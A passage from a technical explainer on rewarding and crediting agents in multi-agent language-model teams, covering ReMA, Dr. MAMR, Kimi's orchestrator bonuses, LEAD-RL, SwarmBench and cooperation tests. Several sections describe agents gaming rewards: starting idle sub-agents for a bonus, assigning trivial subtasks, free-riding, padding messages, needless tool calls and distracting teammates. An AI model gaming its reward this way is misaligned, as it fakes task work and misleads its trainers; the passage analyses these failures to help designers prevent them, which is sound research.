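The same arithmetic applies to failures. With the example's advantage of −0.58, the short attempt receives −0.29 per turn and the long one −0.10. The paper says the shorter failure receives a smaller penalty, but its theorem implies the opposite. The division therefore gives short successes a larger reward per turn and long failures a smaller penalty per turn. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, these effects cancel on average, so the theorem alone does not show that training makes agents lazy.

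The division can still favour the wrong behaviour when success rates differ. Suppose a team uses three ways of working equally often on the same problem, with an average success rate of 40%:

| Way of working | Success rate | Difference from average | Divided by turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner does everything, 2 turns | 50% | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| Careful discussion, 6 turns | 60% | +0.20 | +0.033 |
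| Confused discussion, 6 turns | 10% | −0.30 | −0.050 |

Careful discussion works best, but the division reinforces the planner's solo work more. Once the team stops having confused discussions, the average success rate rises above 50% and training starts to favour careful discussion again, but by then the team may rarely try it. In ReMA's first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others, which fits this explanation.

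The reward in this example is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of the conversation's length. The preference for short conversations comes entirely from the training formula, which acts as a hidden reward. A designer therefore has to check both what the reward function measures and how the algorithm averages over turns. Dividing every attempt by the same constant would keep the updates small without making a turn's weight depend on the conversation's length.

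### Measuring whether an agent contributes

To measure laziness, the researchers prevented the model from using one message when it generated the next, then measured how much its predictions changed. A small change meant the message had little influence. Before training, both agents influenced the conversation substantially. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

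They also tried telling the agents not to give trivial replies, and they developed a fuller remedy called Dr. MAMR. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the teams scored as follows on MATH500:

| Team | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, told to avoid trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with Dr. MAMR | 78.4% |

With the instruction, ReMA solved six more problems out of 500 than it did without it, which could easily be chance. Dr. MAMR, the repaired version, solved 20 more than ordinary ReMA. Averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems, Dr. MAMR scored 58.4%, a single trained agent 55.1%, and ordinary ReMA 52.0%.

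Dr. MAMR removes the division by the number of turns and adds a bonus for influence. To estimate a message's influence during training, it compares the probability of the next message with and without that message in the conversation. One comparison could depend too much on the exact wording, so the method averages the results for messages with similar meanings across different attempts. The printed formula subtracts the two log probabilities in the wrong order, presumably a misprint, and would reward messages with less influence.

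The method also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The reasoner gets a bonus for this if ignoring the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. It first had to learn to restart by training on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning, so some of Dr. MAMR's gain may come from these extra examples.

The researchers tested each part by leaving it out. The full method scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The score fell to 47.9% with the division put back, 45.3% without the influence bonus, and 50.6% without restarts. Scores also fell on the three other sets, though two are so small that a few problems account for the difference. These results are better evidence against the division than the theorem is, and they also show that correcting the formula was not enough by itself.

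Influence is only a proxy for contribution. A confident but wrong message can change what a teammate writes as much as a correct one can, so an agent could earn the bonus by distracting its teammates. Dr. MAMR limits this risk by giving the bonus a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the team's result.

In this study, training collapsed after about 30 steps when another model graded every turn. The researchers attribute the collapse to reward hacking, but their published formula adds the grade to a ratio comparing the new policy with the old one, instead of to the reward. If they implemented it that way, the grades would mostly have affected which updates the algorithm cut off, and the collapse would be weak evidence against grading turns in general.

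### Tasks with hundreds of turns

Researchers have tested most credit methods for language models on much shorter tasks than the 500-step example. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey published in April 2026, gives the usual range as 5 to 30 turns. It warns that in longer tasks, estimating credit for every turn may require too much computation and become too unreliable. It also describes credit assignment among several language models as being at an early stage.

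Methods that replay a conversation from an earlier point need much more computation as tasks get longer. Replaying a 10-turn attempt once from every turn to the end takes 55 extra turns, while a 500-turn attempt takes 125,250. *RREDCoT* (2026), which applies RUDDER's idea to segments of a single model's reasoning, faces the same problem. Sampling new continuations for every segment would make training too slow, but using fewer, longer segments would make the credit less precise. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* likewise argues that earlier methods for dividing rewards among agents and over time do not suit long text, partly because they usually need extra attempts or repeated scoring.

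*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids extra attempts by combining two kinds of credit. Credit for the whole attempt is stable but treats every turn alike, while comparisons between individual steps are more precise but noisier. The method adjusts the mix for each decision based on how improbable the response was under the model. These probabilities have already been calculated, so the method adds almost no computation. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. But these tests involved single agents, so they do not show whether the method can separate one agent's contribution from another's.

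Some of a team's most important decisions are about who does the work. Zhang distinguishes eight levels at which a method can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token, and finds the least research on individual messages and on the orchestrator, the agent that splits up the task and starts sub-agents. The orchestrator's choices can be especially hard to credit because a poor division of work may not cause trouble until many turns later, after several sub-agents have built on it.

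## Rewarding an agent that delegates to others

The methods described so far mostly train a team that someone else has put together. An orchestrator decides whether to use a team, how many sub-agents to start and what each should do, so its reward has to cover those decisions too. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to make all three. Zhang considers the model, which the company describes in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator.

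Suppose a user asks which of 40 companies changed their auditor last year. The orchestrator can search the web itself, or it can write instructions for several sub-agents that search at the same time. Each sub-agent works in its own context (the text a model can read at once) and sends back only its results. The orchestrator reads the results and either starts another group of sub-agents or answers the user. Moonshot doesn't define roles in advance, so the orchestrator invents them for each task. According to the launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's product site, one task can involve up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

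### Training only the orchestrator

The sub-agents are earlier saved versions of the model, and their parameters stay frozen while the orchestrator learns. Moonshot chose this design because training the sub-agents on the shared result would assign credit wrongly. A success would reinforce even a wrong report that the orchestrator had caught, and a failure would discourage useful reports.

When the sub-agents are frozen, the training method doesn't need to determine which of their reports deserve credit. It treats a report as an observation, much like a web page, and updates only the orchestrator. Freezing also ensures that the same instructions keep producing the same range of results during training.

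It solves only part of the credit problem. All of the orchestrator's decisions in an attempt still share one result, and a sub-agent's good or bad luck still adds noise to that result. The sub-agents also can't improve. Moonshot saved computation by starting with small sub-agents and switching to larger ones later, so the orchestrator had to adjust to new ones at least once.

### Two temporary bonuses

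The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

Here r_perf scores the result of the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish depends on the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

The parallel bonus addresses what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything alone. Suppose an untrained orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone but only 40% of the time when it delegates, because its instructions are still poor. Rewarding only success makes delegation rarer, so the orchestrator never gets enough practice to write better instructions. If success earns a reward of 1, adding a bonus of 0.3 for starting sub-agents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for working alone. With practice, delegation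 might then succeed 80% of the time and no longer need the bonus.

But the orchestrator can start sub-agents just for show, giving them pointless tasks while it does the real work itself. It then succeeds 60% of the time and still collects the bonus, for an average of 0.9. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism* and added the completion bonus to prevent it. Suppose the completion bonus is worth up to 0.3, sub-agents with real tasks complete 90% of them, and sub-agents started for show complete none. Real delegation now earns an average of 0.97, compared with 0.9 for starting sub-agents for show.

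An orchestrator can also exploit the completion bonus. If it gave sub-agents trivial tasks, such as "add two and two", and did the real work alone, it would earn 1.2. Whether this works depends on what counts as completing a subtask, which the report does not define.

Neither bonus is potential-based, so adding it may change which policy is best. Permanent bonuses could also make the orchestrator delegate when it shouldn't. On an easy question, it might succeed 95% of the time alone and 80% of the time with sub-agents. A parallel bonus of 0.3 would raise the expected reward for delegating to 1.1, above the 0.95 for working alone. Reducing both weights to zero removes this distortion, along with any reward for trivial subtasks. Zhang warns that serial collapse can return as the bonuses shrink, which is a reason to reduce them gradually.

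Zhang describes the parallel bonus as a reward for genuine speedup over a single agent, but Moonshot's report calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating sub-agents. The difference matters because creating idle sub-agents could earn a reward for instantiation but not one for speedup.

Moonshot appears to have kept the overall design in later versions. A help page, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, again describes frozen sub-agents and a reward that combines the quality of the result, "true parallelism achieved" and the completion rate. The quoted phrase sounds closer to Zhang's description, but it may be a loose summary. A later page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, names the same training method for the swarm built on the K3 model, which is limited to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot could have changed the bonuses or their weights without changing the method's name.

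### Measuring the longest branch

Moonshot also limits how long a team may work, using a measure called *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents that run in parallel. The measure counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each group:

critical steps = Σₜ [S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)]

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that sub-agent i takes.

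Suppose the orchestrator takes 10 steps in total and starts three sub-agents at the same time, which take 20, 30 and 50 steps. The team uses 10 + 50 = 60 critical steps, although it takes 110 steps altogether. If the orchestrator divided the same work into parts of 33, 33 and 34 steps, the team would use 10 + 34 = 44 critical steps. If it waited for the first two sub-agents to finish before starting the third, the team would use 10 + 30 + 50 = 90.

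With a limit of 80 critical steps, the original team could finish its task, but a single agent that needed all 110 steps could not. The limit therefore gives the orchestrator a reason to divide work well even after the bonuses end. Moonshot strengthened this incentive by writing training tasks that were hard for one agent to finish within the limits, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to use sub-agents.

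However, the measure leaves out most of the computation. Starting 99 sub-agents that each take 50 steps also uses 60 critical steps, but 4,960 steps in total. An extra sub-agent that contributes nothing doesn't count against the limit unless it takes more steps than the others in its group. In Jha and colleagues' leaderless teams, by contrast, every token that any agent used reduced the reward. Critical steps are also only a rough guide to waiting time, since one step might take a second and another a minute.

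### Results on search tasks

Moonshot compared the trained swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (tables that need many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp overstates the benefit of teamwork. A long search can fill an agent's context, and Moonshot counted any attempt that ran out of context as a failure. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Both BrowseComp scores come from single runs. Moonshot points out that splitting a search among sub-agents also saves context, but the single agent got most of the same gain by discarding its history.

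Speed is a stronger argument for the swarm. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. WideSearch tasks suit parallel work unusually well because one agent can look up one row of a table while another looks up the next. Moonshot designed its own benchmark around similar work, including downloading many files and reading more than 100 documents.

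These results don't show how much the reward contributed. Moonshot doesn't report the values of λ₁ and λ₂ or the schedule for reducing them, and it doesn't compare the orchestrator with one trained without the bonuses. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. Parallel work may have improved accuracy, or the orchestrator may have been learning to answer better while also collecting a bonus for using sub-agents. Zhang also notes that outsiders lack the data and training details needed to reproduce the system.

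### Rewarding only the final answer

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a team of research agents only if its final answer was correct, with no bonus for delegation, completed subtasks or speed. Unlike Moonshot, they also trained the sub-agents, using one model for both roles. This brought back the credit problem that Moonshot had avoided.

Their method, LEAD-RL, handles it by having another language model judge each sub-agent's report. The judge sees the correct answer, the instructions, the report and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. If A is the team's group-relative advantage, the sub-agent's update uses

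- the larger of A and 0 for a helpful report;
- A for a neutral report;
- the smaller of A and 0 for a harmful report.

The method then scales these values down so that teams with many sub-agents don't dominate the update. The orchestrator always receives A.

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. The successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. A harmful report in the successful attempt now gets 0 instead of +1.73, and a helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58.

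The labels reward sub-agents for reports that the judge labels helpful, although Wu and colleagues describe them as a filter that leaves the reward unchanged. A sub-agent whose reports are labelled neutral in all four attempts gets an average of 0, because the four advantages cancel. If all four reports are labelled helpful, it gets +1.73 once and 0 three times, for an average of +0.43. If all four are labelled harmful, the average is −0.43. Training therefore favours whatever earns the "helpful" label, even though the team's reward depends only on the outcome.

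The researchers compared four versions of a model with 124 billion parameters on BrowseComp. All three kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same model, which had already learned by supervised fine-tuning, meaning that it had trained on example responses:

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.5% | 403 | 12.9% |
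| Orchestrator only, sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 11.2% |
| Both roles, shared team credit | 71.0% | 323 | 13.8% |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 9.9% |

Freezing the sub-agents here left accuracy about two points lower than before reinforcement learning. This does not show that Moonshot's approach fails, because Wu and colleagues used a different model, left out the two bonuses and recorded only 35 training updates for this version. They also suggest that the trained model may suit one role better than the other. If it is trained only as an orchestrator but then also serves as a sub-agent, the orchestrator works with different sub-agents in use than it did in training.

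LEAD-RL was only one point more accurate than supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison has no margins of error, so there may be no real improvement. Critical steps fell much more, from 403 to 244. Wu and colleagues think better reports may have reduced the need for repeated searches, but they did not measure this directly. The drop in harmful reports is weaker evidence because the judge that counted them had also guided the training.

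Learning to delegate seemed to help. Before training, the model's accuracy was 59.0% alone and 58.0% with a swarm. Afterwards, it was 66.5% alone and 73.5% with a swarm. But supervised fine-tuning had already brought the swarm to 72.5%, so reinforcement learning added only one percentage point. An orchestrator may therefore learn much of what it needs from good examples of delegation before anyone has to design a reward for it.

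### When more sub-agents do not save time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten released models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types, from downloading files to finding the cause of a computer failure. The orchestrators had to create sub-agents and choose a model for each from a shared list. They could not use tools or solve the problems themselves.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but did not save the most time. Gao and colleagues measured time savings by dividing the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it actually took. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratio with only a moderate number of sub-agents running at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer than Kimi and saved at least as much time.

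This can happen when the orchestrator is slow. Suppose it plans for ten minutes and then runs ten sub-agents in parallel for one minute each. The work takes 11 minutes instead of 20, so it is 1.8 times as fast. If the orchestrator plans for two minutes and runs three sub-agents for ten minutes each, the work takes 12 minutes instead of 32, which is 2.7 times as fast. A bonus based on the number of sub-agents would be larger for the first plan.

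A high ratio doesn't prove that the work was useful either. If all three sub-agents in the second plan did the same search, the ratio would still be 2.7, even though one sub-agent alone would have finished just as soon. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their measure of speedup and recommend reading it alongside accuracy, critical steps and total tokens.

Kimi's many sub-agents may not be due to the parallel bonus, since Qwen3.5-397B also ran far more at once than most of the other models. Kimi's average accuracy was 32.8, the second lowest of the ten models, while GPT-5.4 led with 50.5. Moonshot had reported much better results, but its orchestrator could use tools and had trained with copies of its own model. SwarmBench removed both advantages, so the low score may reflect the change of conditions more than the training.

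The benchmark also used a language model to score how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Combining was consistently the weakest of the three. Moonshot's bonuses rewarded its orchestrator for starting sub-agents and for completed subtasks, but not for combining the sub-agents' reports well, which affected the reward only through the task result.

### Failures that researchers have measured or inferred

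Zhang's survey lists five ways in which agents can exploit a team's reward. It mentions that researchers have directly measured at least two of them, without identifying which. The evidence varies a good deal:

| Failure | Reward that encourages it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Idle sub-agents | Bonus for parallel work | Moonshot describes the behaviour but gives no rate |
| Free-riding | Shared team reward | Measured in a trained pair of models |
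| Padded messages | Scores for individual messages | Zhang reports it in debate systems, without figures |
| Needless tool calls | Bonus for successful calls | Inferred from the incentive and from methods meant to prevent it |
| Grader drifting with the agents | Scores from a related model | Zhang cites tests that can detect it, but no rate |

Free-riding was measured in the planner and reasoner discussed in the previous section. The survey shows that the other four failures are plausible and that people have seen some of them, but not how common they are.

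Most of the proposed remedies tie the extra reward to something the agent can't easily fake. A bonus of 0.01 per successful tool call gives an agent 0.50 for fifty pointless searches. Two of the methods Zhang covers make that bonus depend on the result of the whole task, so a failed team gains nothing from extra calls, though a successful team could still make unnecessary calls to earn more. To keep a grader from drifting, another method trains it against Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, instead of relying on a second language model. This works only where such a checker exists.

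Zhang lists failures that can occur when an agent learns to orchestrate others. The orchestrator may send nearly all the work to a sub-agent that happened to do slightly better early on, so the others are never properly tested. Zhang found no general remedy for this. The orchestrator may also copy sub-agents' summaries into its own record, which looks like progress but adds no information.

### Credit for working alone

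When an orchestrator delegates and the team succeeds, the result does not show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Comparing past delegated attempts with solo ones can be misleading because a sensible orchestrator delegates harder questions. Suppose it succeeds on 50% of the hard questions it delegates and 90% of the easy ones it answers alone. Delegation seems to reduce success by 40 points. But if the orchestrator would have solved only 30% of the hard questions alone, delegation raised its success on them by 20 points.

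A fair comparison between delegating and not delegating requires trying both from the same starting point. Group-relative training does this for the first decision if some attempts at a question delegate and others do not. Once the orchestrator nearly always makes the same choice, the group contains no alternative to compare it with. Later decisions are even harder to compare, because by then the attempts have found different information and no longer share a starting point.

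A decision not to delegate is also hard to credit because it produces no sub-agent report for a judge to score or a program to remove. Shapley values don't solve this, since they divide credit among a fixed set of agents and the orchestrator's choice determines which agents are in the set. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that specifically credited the decision not to start a sub-agent.

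Zhang argues that no reward based only on what happened can settle the question. That is true of a single attempt, but a designer can return to the decision and run both alternatives, as C3 does for messages. *E$^3$-Orch* (August 2026) describes a similar method that keeps the sub-agents frozen, branches at the orchestrator's decisions, and compares the branches by task performance, resource use and whether the plan was complete enough to carry out. This method can credit the orchestrator for working alone if it does so in one of the branches.

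Precise comparisons take a lot of computation. Suppose delegating at one point raises the chance of success from 55% to 65%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the designer would need about 190 continuations with delegation and 190 without. At 1,500 steps each, that is more than half a million steps to evaluate one decision. Training doesn't need this much precision for every decision because errors average out across many of them, but the agent will still learn small benefits slowly.

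If the two branches are equally likely to succeed, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't favor the one that uses less computation. Counting critical steps doesn't solve this either, because that count leaves out every sub-agent except the slowest. To teach an orchestrator when help isn't worthwhile or when to stop searching, the reward has to count the total work. Zhang found no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

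## Testing whether a team has learned to cooperate

A team's score can rise throughout training even if its members never learn to help each other. In *Certifying cooperation* (2026), the share of agents that reached an exit grew as teams of three trained in a game with coloured lasers. But in the final tests, only about 1% to 3% of episodes contained any act of cooperation. One agent got out alone in 20% to 34% of episodes. Even on the set of layouts where joint success was most common, all three got out in 9 of 75,000 episodes.

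Counting acts of cooperation works only if the designer knows in advance what those acts look like. Otherwise, the designer can still change the team and see what happens to its score.

### Comparing the team with separate agents

The first comparison is with best-of-N, in which N agents work separately and the attempt counts as a success if any of them succeeds. If each agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, best-of-N succeeds with probability

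1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If four agents work independently and each has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A team of four that solves 70% of its problems therefore does far better than one agent but worse than four agents that never communicate.

Running the separate agents is safer than relying on the formula, because the agents tend to fail on the same problems. If each agent solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 30%, but best-of-four reaches only 49%. A team that solved 60% would then outperform the separate agents, even though 60% is below the formula's estimate for them.

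The separate agents also need as much training and computation as the team. For their maze task, Jha and colleagues trained a solo agent on the same problems as the teams, with the same token limit per agent. Each update used 512 solo attempts, to match 128 teams of four. If they had compared a trained team with untrained individuals, they couldn't have separated the benefits of teamwork from those of training.

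Best-of-N requires someone who can recognise a correct answer. Where nobody can, a majority vote among separate answers is a better control. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of teams of language models. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the control could sample several answers. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and others, five agents debated. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%. But a majority vote among the agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

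That vote used less computation than the debate, which makes the result more convincing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a general rule: a control that uses no more resources than the team is enough to rule out a benefit from communication, but showing a benefit requires a control that uses at least as much. For a debate with K agents and T rounds, the number of separate answers that use the same number of tokens is

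KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of tokens in one separate answer, counting the prompt, that the model generates. The second term accounts for the teammates' messages that each agent reads from the previous round. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. The test should therefore compare the team of five with a vote among 20 separate answers, not five.

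Studies with matched budgets disagree about whether single agents or teams perform better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets for reasoning tokens, the single agent did at least as well as the teams, unless its ability to use its context was sufficiently degraded. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-configured teams used computation more efficiently than single agents. The best design had several models answer in parallel and others combine their answers. A designer therefore has to run the comparison on the task at hand.

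If a task has separate parts, one agent that does all of them is another useful control. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each add a feature to their own copy of a program. The benchmark then merges the changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. *Relic* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 of these tasks, one agent succeeded 26 times and a standard pair 13 times. A pair organised differently succeeded 28 times, so splitting the work need not lower the success rate.

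### Switching off communication

If the team does better than separate agents, the next step is to find out whether its messages are the reason. One test is to blank out the messages and see whether the score falls, but Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that a neural network can fail simply because it has never seen a blank message, even if the messages were useless. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second set of teams without messages. A quicker option is to replace the messages with ones from other episodes, so that agents still receive familiar input but with the wrong content.

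To test whether agents are communicating, the designer has to measure how messages affect the receiver, as the influence bonus in Dr. MAMR does, because messages can contain information without changing what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games with new payoffs in every round, and let them exchange messages before acting. The messages helped predict what their sender would do next, but in 89% of the smallest games and about 98% or more of the larger ones, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. In another test, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training, and the original messages still predicted the sender's actions about as well as before. They did so because the same internal layers of the network produced both messages and actions. When separate networks produced them,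 the relationship nearly vanished.

Messages can affect the receiver without helping the team. CooperBench agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of pairs that could not communicate. The messages did reduce editing conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of attempts had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues describe a pair that agreed on which lines each agent would edit but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the program failed its tests.

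Giving agents mismatched messages as a placebo can show whether the content of the messages matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this placebo in a task that divides the evidence among the agents, so they need to share it. The debating agents did worse than agents that received mismatched messages, and worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. They did beat a control with a smaller budget, and that comparison alone could have suggested that they were cooperating.

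### Replacing one member

The designer can test whether an agent contributes by replacing it with one that does nothing. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) proposes a similar test for lazy agents, in which the designer overwrites an agent's information about itself and considers the agent lazy if the team's reward stays the same.

This test gives no credit to agents that duplicate each other's work, just as the difference reward gives none to the two rovers at site A. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with three agents that all produce the same perfect answer. The designer should therefore also try removing agents in pairs or larger groups.

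The test can also make a useless agent look essential. If its teammates have learned to wait for its messages before answering, they will wait forever when an idle agent replaces it, and the team will fail even though it has lost no useful work. To check for this, the designer can have the replacement send ordinary-looking messages with no useful content, or train the remaining agents further. If the team recovers after more training, it can manage without the missing agent. This doesn't prove that the agent did nothing before, since its teammates may have learned to do its work.

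The estimate of an agent's contribution also depends on what replaces the agent. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) points out that an idle agent can still get in its teammates' way, and that few simulators let the designer remove an agent completely. An agent that acts at random can be worse. In the simulations in *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), random agents hit the edges of the map or destroyed apple trees. Estimates of an agent's contribution differed by an average of 73.1 reward units depending on whether its replacement was idle or random.

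Replacing an agent with an untrained one, rather than removing it, tests whether the role needs that particular agent. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that removing an agent from a team of language models lowered success in 91% of the cases tested. Changing the agent's underlying model had much smaller effects, and raised success in 46% of cases. Most of the roles were useful, but many did not depend on the model that filled them. Likewise, if a team does just as well with an untrained planner as with a trained one, training the planner has achieved little, even if the team does badly without a planner.

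### Adding members

A team may have learned a way of working that succeeds only at the size it trained with. The designer can test this by adding agents, but best-of-N also improves with more agents, so each team size needs its own control. If each agent succeeds 30% of the time alone, best-of-eight succeeds 94% of the time and best-of-sixteen 99.7%, which leaves almost no room for cooperation to help. Jha and colleagues' six-agent maze teams beat best-of-six by about seven points, but separate agents also approached perfect success at the largest team sizes.

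On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brings another feature that has to pass its tests, some of this decline may occur simply because larger teams have more chances to fail. A pair would succeed 68.6% of the time if each feature independently passed about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

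### Pairing the agents with strangers

Agents that train together can develop private conventions, habits that work only because their partners share them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time, but a separately trained pair may settle on a different one. If many pairs' choices are spread evenly across the nine levers, two agents from different pairs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which they could do without having trained together because it is the only one that stands out.

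Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to this choice. Ordinary joint training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return when the two agents follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

A relabelling swaps names without changing the rules or rewards, for example by exchanging two levers that both pay 1. If an agent prefers one of the nine levers that pay 1, its partner is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the agent earns 0.11 on average. No relabelling can swap the lever that pays 0.9 with another, so agents that choose it always match.

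Hu and colleagues then tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. They try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, then had each agent play with a copy of itself and with the other 11:

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with the others |
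|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with copies of themselves are almost identical, so they don't predict how well the agents will play with unfamiliar partners. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Such conventions are harmless if the same agents will always work together, but they become a problem when someone replaces or retrains one member, or when a person joins the team.

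Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. In Hanabi, it relabelled the colours. One of the trained agents still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are swapped.

Pairing agents from separate training runs, known as *cross-play*, is much cheaper than recruiting people. It also seems a reasonable substitute for pairing agents that different engineers built. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used 11 versions of the code to train Other-Play agents for another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from the others. However, they tested only one game and one method, and had discarded another 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners.

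Cross-play is a less reliable guide to how agents will do with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent from ordinary training, although the second agent had scored 20.99 with partners from training runs that differed only in random seed. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar drop in three-player games. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and 12.18 in mixed teams with bots that imitated human players. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants.

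Language models may adapt better to unfamiliar partners. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, while mixed teams with one Grok 3 Mini scored in between. The stronger model raised the score by about 1.7 even when it took only a fifth of the turns. The mixed teams' scores did not collapse as the specialised agents' had, perhaps because both models had learned many of the same conventions from human writing. But the study mixed only one pair of models, both now old, and both scored far below perfect.

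Agents may score low with a new partner because they rely on private conventions or because the partner is a weak player. The designer should also check how well that partner does with its own team.

In Hanabi, researchers can look for the conventions directly. Fukushima and Puphal (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, 2026) calculated how often each play should fail if hints had only their literal meaning. Agents trained to read hints literally failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted, while the most convention-dependent agents failed 21.7 points less often. The researchers then prevented those agents from making plays that seemed to rely on a convention. Blocking any common play disrupts the game, so they also blocked random plays equally often and compared the effects. Blocking one convention had little extra effect because the agents conveyed the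 same meaning in other situations. Blocking several together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 for blocking each one separately.

A designer who replaces a team member or switches off messages should likewise compare the effect with that of an equally large disruption that leaves the suspected contribution intact.

### From symptom to first remedy

The same symptom can have several causes, so it is worth running the test before changing the reward:

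| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Sharing helps only teammates | Make agents share; see if only teammates' rewards rise | Team reward |
| One agent does everything | Weak credit for the others | Replace the others with idle agents; see if the score holds | Difference rewards |
| Busy but useless helpers | Bonus for activity | Swap in reports from other problems; see if the score holds | Phase out the bonus |
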